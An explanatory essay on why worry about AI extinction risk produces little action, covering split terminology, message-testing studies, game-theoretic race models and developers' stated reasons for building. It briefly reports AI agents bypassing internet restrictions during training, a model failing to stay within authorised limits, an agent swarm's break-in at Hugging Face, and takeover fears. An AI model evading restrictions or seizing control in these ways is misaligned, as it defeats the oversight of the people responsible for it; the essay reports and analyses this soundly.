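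He was closer to the truth about common knowledge. While company heads were warning of catastrophe, the American president was calling the warnings a hoax and a quarter of Americans took them for marketing. Many people now know that others are afraid, but they disagree about whether the fear is justified and what to do about it.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution that has ignored a serious danger won't start behaving sensibly after the next warning. OpenAI's conduct since July gives him some support. On 20 September, another of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But OpenAI then suspended more of its work than it had in August. It also shelved a new model that did not reliably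 stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This response looks more like the gradual rise in concern that Grace described, at least inside one company.

The public is a harder test for both of them. If embarrassment were the main thing keeping worried Americans from acting, seeing company heads share their fear should have led at least some of them to act. The midterm elections showed little sign of this, although eight weeks may be too short for concern to spread from person to person.

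## The lack of common words for the danger

Someone who has got over the embarrassment of talking about AI can still be misunderstood. She tells a friend that she worries about AI safety, and he agrees, thinking of chatbots that give bad medical advice. They now wrongly believe that they share an opinion, though neither is in denial or hiding what they think. According to this explanation, people can't act together against a danger that they call by different names, or that most of them can picture only as a film scene.

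If a lack of words is the obstacle, people should respond more strongly to a better-worded description of the same danger, even if it teaches them nothing new. If they respond only to new facts, vocabulary was probably not the obstacle.

### How "AI safety" came to mean two things

Andrew Critch gave a short history of the term "AI safety" in a 2020 podcast, and jbkjr's blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes him at length. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to show how a badly designed system might do unintended harm. Critch credits that paper, and a research agenda from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with making safety a normal subject for AI researchers. Before 2018, he says, it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all, so people who feared extinction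 used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it.

Critch wasn't sure that using "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction had been a mistake, but by 2020 he thought it was causing confusion. He had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes the words literally. Safety usually means preventing sudden harm in a particular place, such as a crash. Extinction might instead happen over years, through many AI systems with many owners, and Critch noted that people often treat problems of that kind as ethics. He preferred "existential safety".

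This is one man's recollection, but both meanings are still in use. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to warn their audiences about rogue AI, and it called the prevention of extinction "a cause sometimes dubbed AI safety." AI companies also use "safety" to mean stopping chatbots from insulting people or giving them dangerous advice. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks and leave out bias and free speech.

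Other terms have split in similar ways:

| Term | What one speaker may mean | What another may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A self-driving car hits someone because of a design fault | A superintelligence with a design fault kills everyone |
| Alignment | An AI system does what its user wants | All AI systems together serve humanity's interests |
| AGI | AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can | Superintelligence |
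| Loss of control | An AI agent gets round a restriction | Humans can never again correct or switch off AI |
| Existential risk | The possibility of human extinction | The possibility of anything that permanently ruins humanity's prospects |
| p(doom), short for "probability of doom" | The chance that AI kills everyone | The chance that AI goes very badly, including ways that people survive |

Two researchers can agree on the word "alignment" and still disagree about the danger. Paul Christiano expects humanity to lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, by which he roughly means that an AI system tries to do what its user wants. Critch thinks extinction is more likely to come from the combined effects of many AI systems, each of which may be trying to do what its user wants. He compares this to pollution. Nobody wants dirty air, but people drive to work because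 they get the benefit and everyone shares the harm. If a company proved that its model was aligned in Christiano's sense, Christiano would have good reason for relief, but Critch would have much less.

The term "AGI" can cause confusion even when people agree on its definition. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AGI could be as little as three years away, then used "superintelligence" for the same thing in the next paragraph. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human existence without qualifying as either. It calls the systems to worry about "prepotent AI", meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humans have and that humans could not stop. Because few people outside the field have adopted the term, someone who thinks AGI is a long way off may conclude that the danger is too. That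 doesn't follow if Critch and Krueger are right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised "existential risk", used the term for more than extinction. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), an essay critical of the whole field, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition would also cover a fair and sustainable society that never made another major technological advance. Most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe. Critch wanted to reserve the term for extinction because people can more easily agree on what extinction is.

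Experts don't always mean the same thing by catastrophic risk from AI either. The survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about it. One answered that people think it is impossible. Another wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. A third named the idea that catastrophe would come from rogue AI and not from slow harm to society. These experts could all sign the same statement about catastrophic risk and still ask a government for quite different laws.

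### What climate change has that AI lacks

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, contrasts AI with climate change. He argues that thermometers, satellites and ice cores let people see and measure warming, and that there is "a settled vocabulary for what to do about it." Governments count emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and in the Paris Agreement they set limits in degrees. Australia now requires listed companies to report their climate risks. Chatonsky finds that the only safeguards against losing control of AI are a few underfunded institutes, some voluntary commitments and a group of alignment researchers who would fit in one conference hall. He proposes an international scientific panel on AI whose tasks would include agreeing on definitions of dangerous capability.

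A government can tell voters how many tonnes of emissions it has cut, but nobody can say by how much a new law has reduced the chance of extinction from AI. The nearest thing to a unit in AI law is computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model might do. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it.

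But the history of climate policy suggests that agreed terms can follow action as well as lead to it. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. They did not formally adopt a limit of two degrees until 2010. By then they had been holding annual conferences for 15 years, which had given them a reason to agree on a number. AI may lack settled terms partly because governments have done so little about it.

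Good terms do not ensure a response either. The Norwegians whom Norgaard interviewed had a name for global warming and still did little about it. Chatonsky himself says the world has not done enough about the climate.

### Science fiction as the shared picture

Most people who picture AI escaping human control draw on films. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories come from Hollywood and science fiction, and that they distract the public from what the technology can currently do. One academic said that writers such as Bostrom tell wonderful stories about AGI, which makes it easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk. Grba accepts that science fiction can supply useful metaphors, but considers it a poor basis for a forecast because it is drama written to entertain.

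Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public pressure over AI, write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* have given people a way to imagine losing control of AI. They add that the same films may make an AI takeover seem to belong in stories about supervillains. Someone who mentions the danger has to start by explaining that there will be no robots with guns.

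Fiction has helped rouse people before. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with influencing opinion and policy. They think it worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this view, a film works best when it reminds people of something that has happened.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals listened to a script about AI and turned a dial to show their reactions. In July 2026 the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script instead told the story of the Hugging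 Face break-in and admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but these comparisons did not lead them to dismiss the danger. Many were horrified, and Engagious concluded that the story made catastrophe plausible to people who had seen it as conjecture.

The researchers changed several parts of the script at once, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement. Their summary gives no scores, but it suggests that science fiction does less harm when speakers can point to a real event and admit that it resembles science fiction.

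### Experiments with words and with facts

Some critics argue that words such as "think" and "decide" make people imagine that the machine has a mind, and so inflate both hopes and fears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that such language may make speculative dangers more vivid, but says researchers have yet to establish this.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. In their study, 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, in a version with or without anthropomorphic language. The first might say that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second that nobody understands "the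 mechanisms behind them." The wording made little difference: when the researchers combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control.

Another 97 participants did change their opinions after reading unedited excerpts from articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. They had a worse view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that tests could make AI safe. The evidence for both changes is strong, though it comes from comparing the same people before and after reading, with no group that read something else. Hou and colleagues found no clear change in whether people thought humans might lose control, the question closest to extinction. They asked different questions about this before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.

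This result suggests that facts matter more than wording, but Hou and colleagues compared only two ways of describing ordinary AI systems. They did not compare "AI safety" with "extinction", or "accident" with "takeover", so the effects of different names for the danger remain largely untested.

A small pilot study came closer to doing so. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. One listed the experts who are worried, another explained why machines might pursue goals too literally, another used an analogy for superintelligence, and the last told a story about humans gradually losing control. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. The story raised concern most, but with 25 people per text the differences could easily be due to chance. Wilson also recruited 20 participants from friends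 and family, and asked everyone directly whether the text had changed their minds, which encourages people to say yes out of politeness.

People seem to respond more when they hear the whole argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report on a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

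The study had no comparison group, Soares is one of its co-authors, and the audience had chosen to hear a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if newcomers were learning an argument. People who already knew it had less to learn, and any of them could already have used the existing vocabulary.

A result from Hoes and Gilardi does support the idea that words fail to convey the danger. Their participants rated how large the impact of various outcomes would be if they occurred, and on average gave the existential risks of AI about the same rating as its immediate harms, such as bias and lost jobs. Either they didn't take the statements to mean that everyone might die, or they used the ten-point scale too loosely to show a difference.

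### Whether to say "extinction"

People who want the public to act disagree over whether to mention extinction at all. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about something else, because reminders of death make people defensive, and because people underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They also note that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the news covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots.

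Their main evidence is a test of messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed people four at a time. People picked the most and least compelling, considering what would make them sign a petition or contact their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and ranked fourth or lower in every age group the researchers describe.

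The test ranked messages by preference and did not measure action, such as signing a petition, so even the theme that came last might move people to act. The explanation that people avoid the topic because they fear death also looks weak. In focus groups, the theme of children led participants to talk about teenagers who had killed themselves, so the subject of death did not put them off. More than a dozen laboratories also repeated one of the underlying theory's classic experiments with about 1,500 people and could not reproduce the effect. The researchers' point about personal experience fits their results better, since most people have a job or know a child.

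Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already argued the opposite in 2025, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They give four reasons to speak plainly about extinction. Listeners notice when someone argues from a concern that isn't their real one. Officials are more receptive than campaigners expect. Rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to start with familiar problems and work up to the danger of extinction.

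Soares recalls dinners where people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists who might use it, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improved itself until it wiped out humanity. The guests had apparently chosen the milder topic to suit the politicians in the room. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares adds that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. If he is right, softer words make the warning seem a bit ridiculous as well as unclear.

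The British campaign group ControlAI has tried plain speech on a larger scale. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she briefed more than 70 members of the British parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. ControlAI says it has now briefed over 150 parliamentarians on extinction risk, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that more than 125 lawmakers supported its campaign. A Labour MP also introduced a bill the group had drafted to ban superintelligence, though bills of that type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

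These results show that politicians will listen to a direct warning about extinction and that some will put their names to it. They don't show that the direct warning works better than a milder one, because nobody briefed a comparable group of politicians about job losses or deepfakes instead. Politicians who accept such a meeting may also be unusually open to the subject. Soares and Yudkowsky say that they are not experts in politics.

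The two camps are partly talking about different audiences. An official who spends an hour with an expert can hear the whole argument and ask questions, but a voter who sees one sentence in an advertisement can't. Trippenbach and colleagues tested roughly the voter's situation. The script that worked best for Engagious used both approaches. It began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to Hugging Face, and only then said that AI itself might threaten humanity.

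### What people understand without the vocabulary

Americans can tell a pollster that they worry about AI without knowing the word "alignment". In a 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June 2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents both thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

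The pollsters asked about extinction in ordinary English. Some respondents may have pictured a film or answered carelessly, but many others must have understood the question and still ranked AI below other concerns. A lack of common words alone can't explain their inaction. The wording of the odds has also become easier to follow. Axios observed in September 2026 that people outside the companies increasingly hear such odds as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment.

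Vocabulary may matter more when people have to say what they want done. Engagious found that conservatives were wary of "more regulation" but more receptive to specific measures, such as government testing, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. Respondents supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Most Americans support "safety standards", but the term is so loose that a government could satisfy the public with rules about how chatbots speak to users. Voters who had meant something stronger would have no agreed phrase for demanding it.

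The explanation is weakest for AI developers, who coined or popularised many of these terms, argue about the definitions at work and can say exactly which outcome they fear. Evan Hubinger did not need new words for his warning, and his company is still building AI.

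## Why people who fear AI keep building it

AI developers have the vocabulary and technical knowledge to discuss the risk, and some of them are afraid. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he gave a rough personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, added that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Christiano's estimate for a single year is 4,000 times that limit.

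### The reasons developers give

Dario Amodei has explained at length why he builds AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar claim in a post of 30 November, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and pointing to science, medicine and national security (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

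Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he rejects the comparison with rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" whose odds nobody can change. He thinks a careful company can lower the risk for everyone by showing that careful work is possible and profitable, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, for example, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it.

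Developers also say that nobody can make a dangerous system safe without having one to study. A psychologist writing in Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, compares this to spaceflight, which engineers can study from the ground but can't really test there. Amodei gives the same reason for seeing little sense in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. The Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support, because METR could learn how hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack only because the agents existed and had left a record.

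The psychologist thinks the race may be the most important reason. Each company expects somebody to build superintelligence anyway, and wants to get there first because it considers itself the responsible one. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes a more extreme version of this belief. Some researchers expect the first AI that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that it could stop every other project, by hacking, persuasion or force. If they also think they can align such a system, they will see working as fast as possible as a way to protect humanity. Altman and Brockman, however, want a competitive ecosystem rather than a single winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

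### Developers who would accept replacement

A few people in the field don't regard the end of humanity as a disaster, as long as AI survives. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a press account of a quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

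That account is second-hand, but Richard Sutton has spoken for himself. Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well. He asked an audience to imagine that AI takes over and kills everyone, then said, "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He found it arrogant to think the human form should last for ever.

People who hold this view don't count the outcome as a loss, so their actions don't conflict with their beliefs. But their view can't explain much of the industry's behaviour. Altman wrote on 30 November that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more, and Amodei's case for AI rests on human health and freedom. Musk, who has a third attitude, said in 2025 that he had become somewhat reconciled to AI turning out badly, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." He wants humanity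 to survive but no longer treats its survival as depending on him.

### Why two careful firms would both build

Some invented numbers make the race argument easier to judge. Suppose that only two firms, A and B, can build superintelligence, that each thinks it is the more careful one, and that both care only about human survival. Firm A puts the chance of human extinction at 20% if both build, 15% if only A builds, 25% if only B builds, and zero if neither does. Firm B's estimates are the same with the names swapped.

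If firm B builds, firm A faces a 20% risk if it builds too and a 25% risk if it stops, so it should build. If B stops, A faces no risk if it also stops and a 15% risk if it builds, so it should stop. Each firm should therefore do what it expects the other to do. Once both are building, neither can reduce the risk by stopping alone, although both would be safer if they stopped together. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

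A should stop if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will stop too. Let *p* be that chance. If A stops, the risk is 25 × (1 − *p*) percent. If A builds, the risk is 15*p* + 20 × (1 − *p*) percent. The two are equal when *p* is 0.25. This threshold is low, but it rises if A thinks B is reckless. If A puts the risk at 60% when only B builds, it needs to be about 73% sure that B will stop. More rivals also make it harder to be confident. If each of four rivals is 80% likely to stop, and they decide independently, the chance that all four stop is only 41%.

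Now suppose A also wants the money. It would accept 20 percentage points of extra risk to have the market to itself, and 10 points to share the market with B.

| Who builds | Risk of extinction, in A's opinion | Risk that A would accept for its profit | Risk minus profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Only B | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wants the lowest possible number in the last column, and building now gives a lower number whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up at 10, when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Firms that cared only about survival could stop as soon as each could see that the other had stopped. When profit matters this much, A would cheat even if it were certain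 that B was keeping the agreement, so somebody would have to punish cheating.

Both versions assume that each firm is right to think itself safer than the other, which can't be true of both. If the risk is 20% whichever firm builds, as an outsider might estimate, A never makes the world more dangerous by stopping, even if B carries on. The race argument therefore depends heavily on a company's opinion of its own carefulness, where Critch expected optimism bias to appear.

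In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a different model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in which every team builds and chooses only how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down. The winner is the team with the highest skill after subtracting its level of precaution, and the winner's precautions determine whether disaster follows. In the simplest version, where nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team chooses the level

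*s* = *μ* / (*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1, which means complete safety. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The enmity between teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, when a rival's safe victory seems as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. With four teams *s* falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If the four also hate each other as much as possible, it is three quarters.

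In this model, a new company can make the world more dangerous by entering the race, however worried its founders are. That is uncomfortable for the industry, because worry about rivals led people to found several of its companies. Musk helped found OpenAI partly out of alarm at Page's attitude. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever left it and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that a company in the lead can do more to move others towards safety but also speeds up the whole field.

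His defence is that setting an example can raise everyone's standards, an effect that does occur but that the model leaves out. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, Altman almost immediately made the same promise for OpenAI.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. OpenAI has begun publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the industry to use that measure to set limits on superintelligence. Rivals who read these scores learn how far ahead OpenAI is. The firms in the invented example instead needed to know whether the other had stopped.

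The same reasoning applies to states. Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and Semafor reported in January that he wanted democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has complained of "industrial-scale distillation", meaning training a model on the outputs of a better one. If China's progress depends partly on such copying, a slower American industry would not automatically give China the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that China is too far behind for a slowdown to end the West's dominance. The risk of losing the lead is harder to dismiss for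 a long halt than for a delay of a few months, since a trailing state would have time to catch up by its own efforts.

### What outsiders suspect

Many outsiders think the real reason is money. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei asked for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it. The company had just finished two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares on the prospect of a $30 trillion market. It listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Quartz reported that Amodei himself had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

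If money is the main motive, companies should slow down when it costs them little and find reasons not to when it costs a lot. Employees have a financial incentive too. A researcher may believe that AI will probably kill everyone, but that resigning wouldn't prevent it, and meanwhile the job pays six or seven figures. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this reasoning but think people are less calculating than it implies.

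Curiosity could keep people at work even without money. In 2015 a New Yorker writer heard Geoffrey Hinton explain why he continued his research although he expected political systems to misuse it. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." His explanation is useful evidence because it is unflattering to him. Even so, he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

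Status may help explain how people in the field talk about extinction. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that until then "there will be great companies." Yudkowsky and Soares notice that the remark contains no grief or horror. They guess that some people in the field repeated such things to sound visionary, without imagining their own families dead. If they are right, these speakers never believed what they said in a way that could have changed their conduct. This explanation might fit Altman's joke better than Christiano's statement, which gives a time limit and describes a mechanism.

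Self-selection is another possible explanation. Anyone who concludes that superintelligence can't be made safe is unlikely to found a company to build it, so the people in charge will mostly be those who persuaded themselves otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of these people beforehand, and almost all had seen the arguments. Amodei describes the question of whether to work in AI at all as "haunting", and he decided that he should.

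On this account, people who work at the companies should be less worried than equally well-informed people outside. Hubinger and Christiano don't fit this well, since both are insiders and very worried. But both believe that working inside can help, and the companies may be selecting for that belief rather than for a lack of worry. A survey of researchers who turned down jobs at these companies would provide the best evidence, but nobody appears to have done one.

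The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the process by which people with ordinary consciences do harm without feeling guilty. He described eight mechanisms, of which five fit AI developers fairly well. In moral justification, people excuse the harm by pointing to a worthy purpose, such as curing disease. In advantageous comparison, they set their conduct beside something worse, such as that of a careless rival. They displace responsibility when they say that events or authorities compelled them, as Musk did when he said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not." They diffuse responsibility when thousands of colleagues each do a small part of the work. In euphemistic labelling, they use mild or playful words, such as "p(doom)", which makes the death of everyone easier to discuss casually.

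Two other mechanisms, dehumanising the victims and blaming them, hardly apply when the victims would include the developers' own children. The evidence also comes from outside AI. A 2005 study by Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that staff who carried out executions at maximum-security prisons in three southern American states showed more moral disengagement than colleagues who took no part. Executioners are certain to harm someone else, whereas AI developers are risking harm to themselves as well as others.

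The larger difficulty is that a good reason can have the same form as Bandura's mechanisms. A surgeon can justify cutting people open by the worthy purpose and by comparison with leaving them untreated, and both reasons are sound. The theory becomes testable if it predicts that developers will change their reasons but keep their conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say this happened with China, which developers now mention readily but didn't mention when OpenAI began in 2015. Amodei's case against a pause has changed too. In 2023 he argued that the models were too weak to be worth studying, and now he argues that authoritarian states might win. He can answer that both models and Chinese companies have improved a great deal since then. He has also changed part of his conclusion and now wants to slow down.

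David Krueger, a computer scientist who wrote ARCHES with Critch, emphasizes a research culture that treated the risk of extinction as science fiction. If he is right, many researchers began their careers without thinking about extinction and would speak up once the subject became respectable. Bengio's account of himself fits this explanation, as does the number of staff who spoke up in 2026. But the founders of the companies don't fit it. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."

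### What the companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Firm A would behave this way in the invented example. After promising to stop whatever B did, it would see that this could leave B building alone, and would make its promise conditional. A company that cared only about money would have made the same change, since pausing alone also loses revenue. The change does show that the pledge, on which Anthropic had built part of its reputation, was weaker than it looked.

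On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sutskever both signed it. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz covered it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 by Willison's later count.

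Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, though some press accounts described their statement as a call for a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi), Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and takes "pause" to mean stepping on the brakes and "pace" to mean not strapping a giant rocket engine to the car.

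OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so signing it took less courage than resigning. The signatures are still evidence against the idea that staff never think about the danger. They are less useful for deciding whether staff keep building AI because of the race between companies or because of moral disengagement. People caught in a race would ask a government to act because no company can restrain its rivals, but so would people who wanted somebody else to be responsible.

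In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed on by companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments, but he did not propose to stop training. Musk doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If Musk is right that research won't slow, the danger from AI that companies use internally would keep growing.

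Both companies then delayed some of their work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which its leaders said came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues.

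Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October filing for its share sale. The filing listed the delay among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when pretraining starts. The company also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before the listing. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

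Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds were about to buy them anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. The theory that money decides everything predicts small, cheap pauses. The six-week delay fits that prediction well, but Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June fits it less well. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of its lead over rivals as a result, though that is his own estimate.

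On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. NDTV Profit adds that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI is therefore in the position of a firm in an assurance game, and would remain there if companies promised to respect limits that no one checked.

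### Staff who left and staff who stayed

Resigning from an AI company is expensive, so doing it is some evidence that a person's fears are sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

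Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned a few weeks later and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%. He joined Anthropic within the month.

More recent departures had other causes, so a resignation over ethics isn't always evidence that someone fears extinction. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril from AI and other threats. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it permitted what Down To Earth calls "killer drones". He objected to how people use AI, rather than to the risk that it will escape their control.

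Christiano, by contrast, accepted a seat on OpenAI's board because he thinks developers can do a lot on their own, by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. He believes "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk." Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic.

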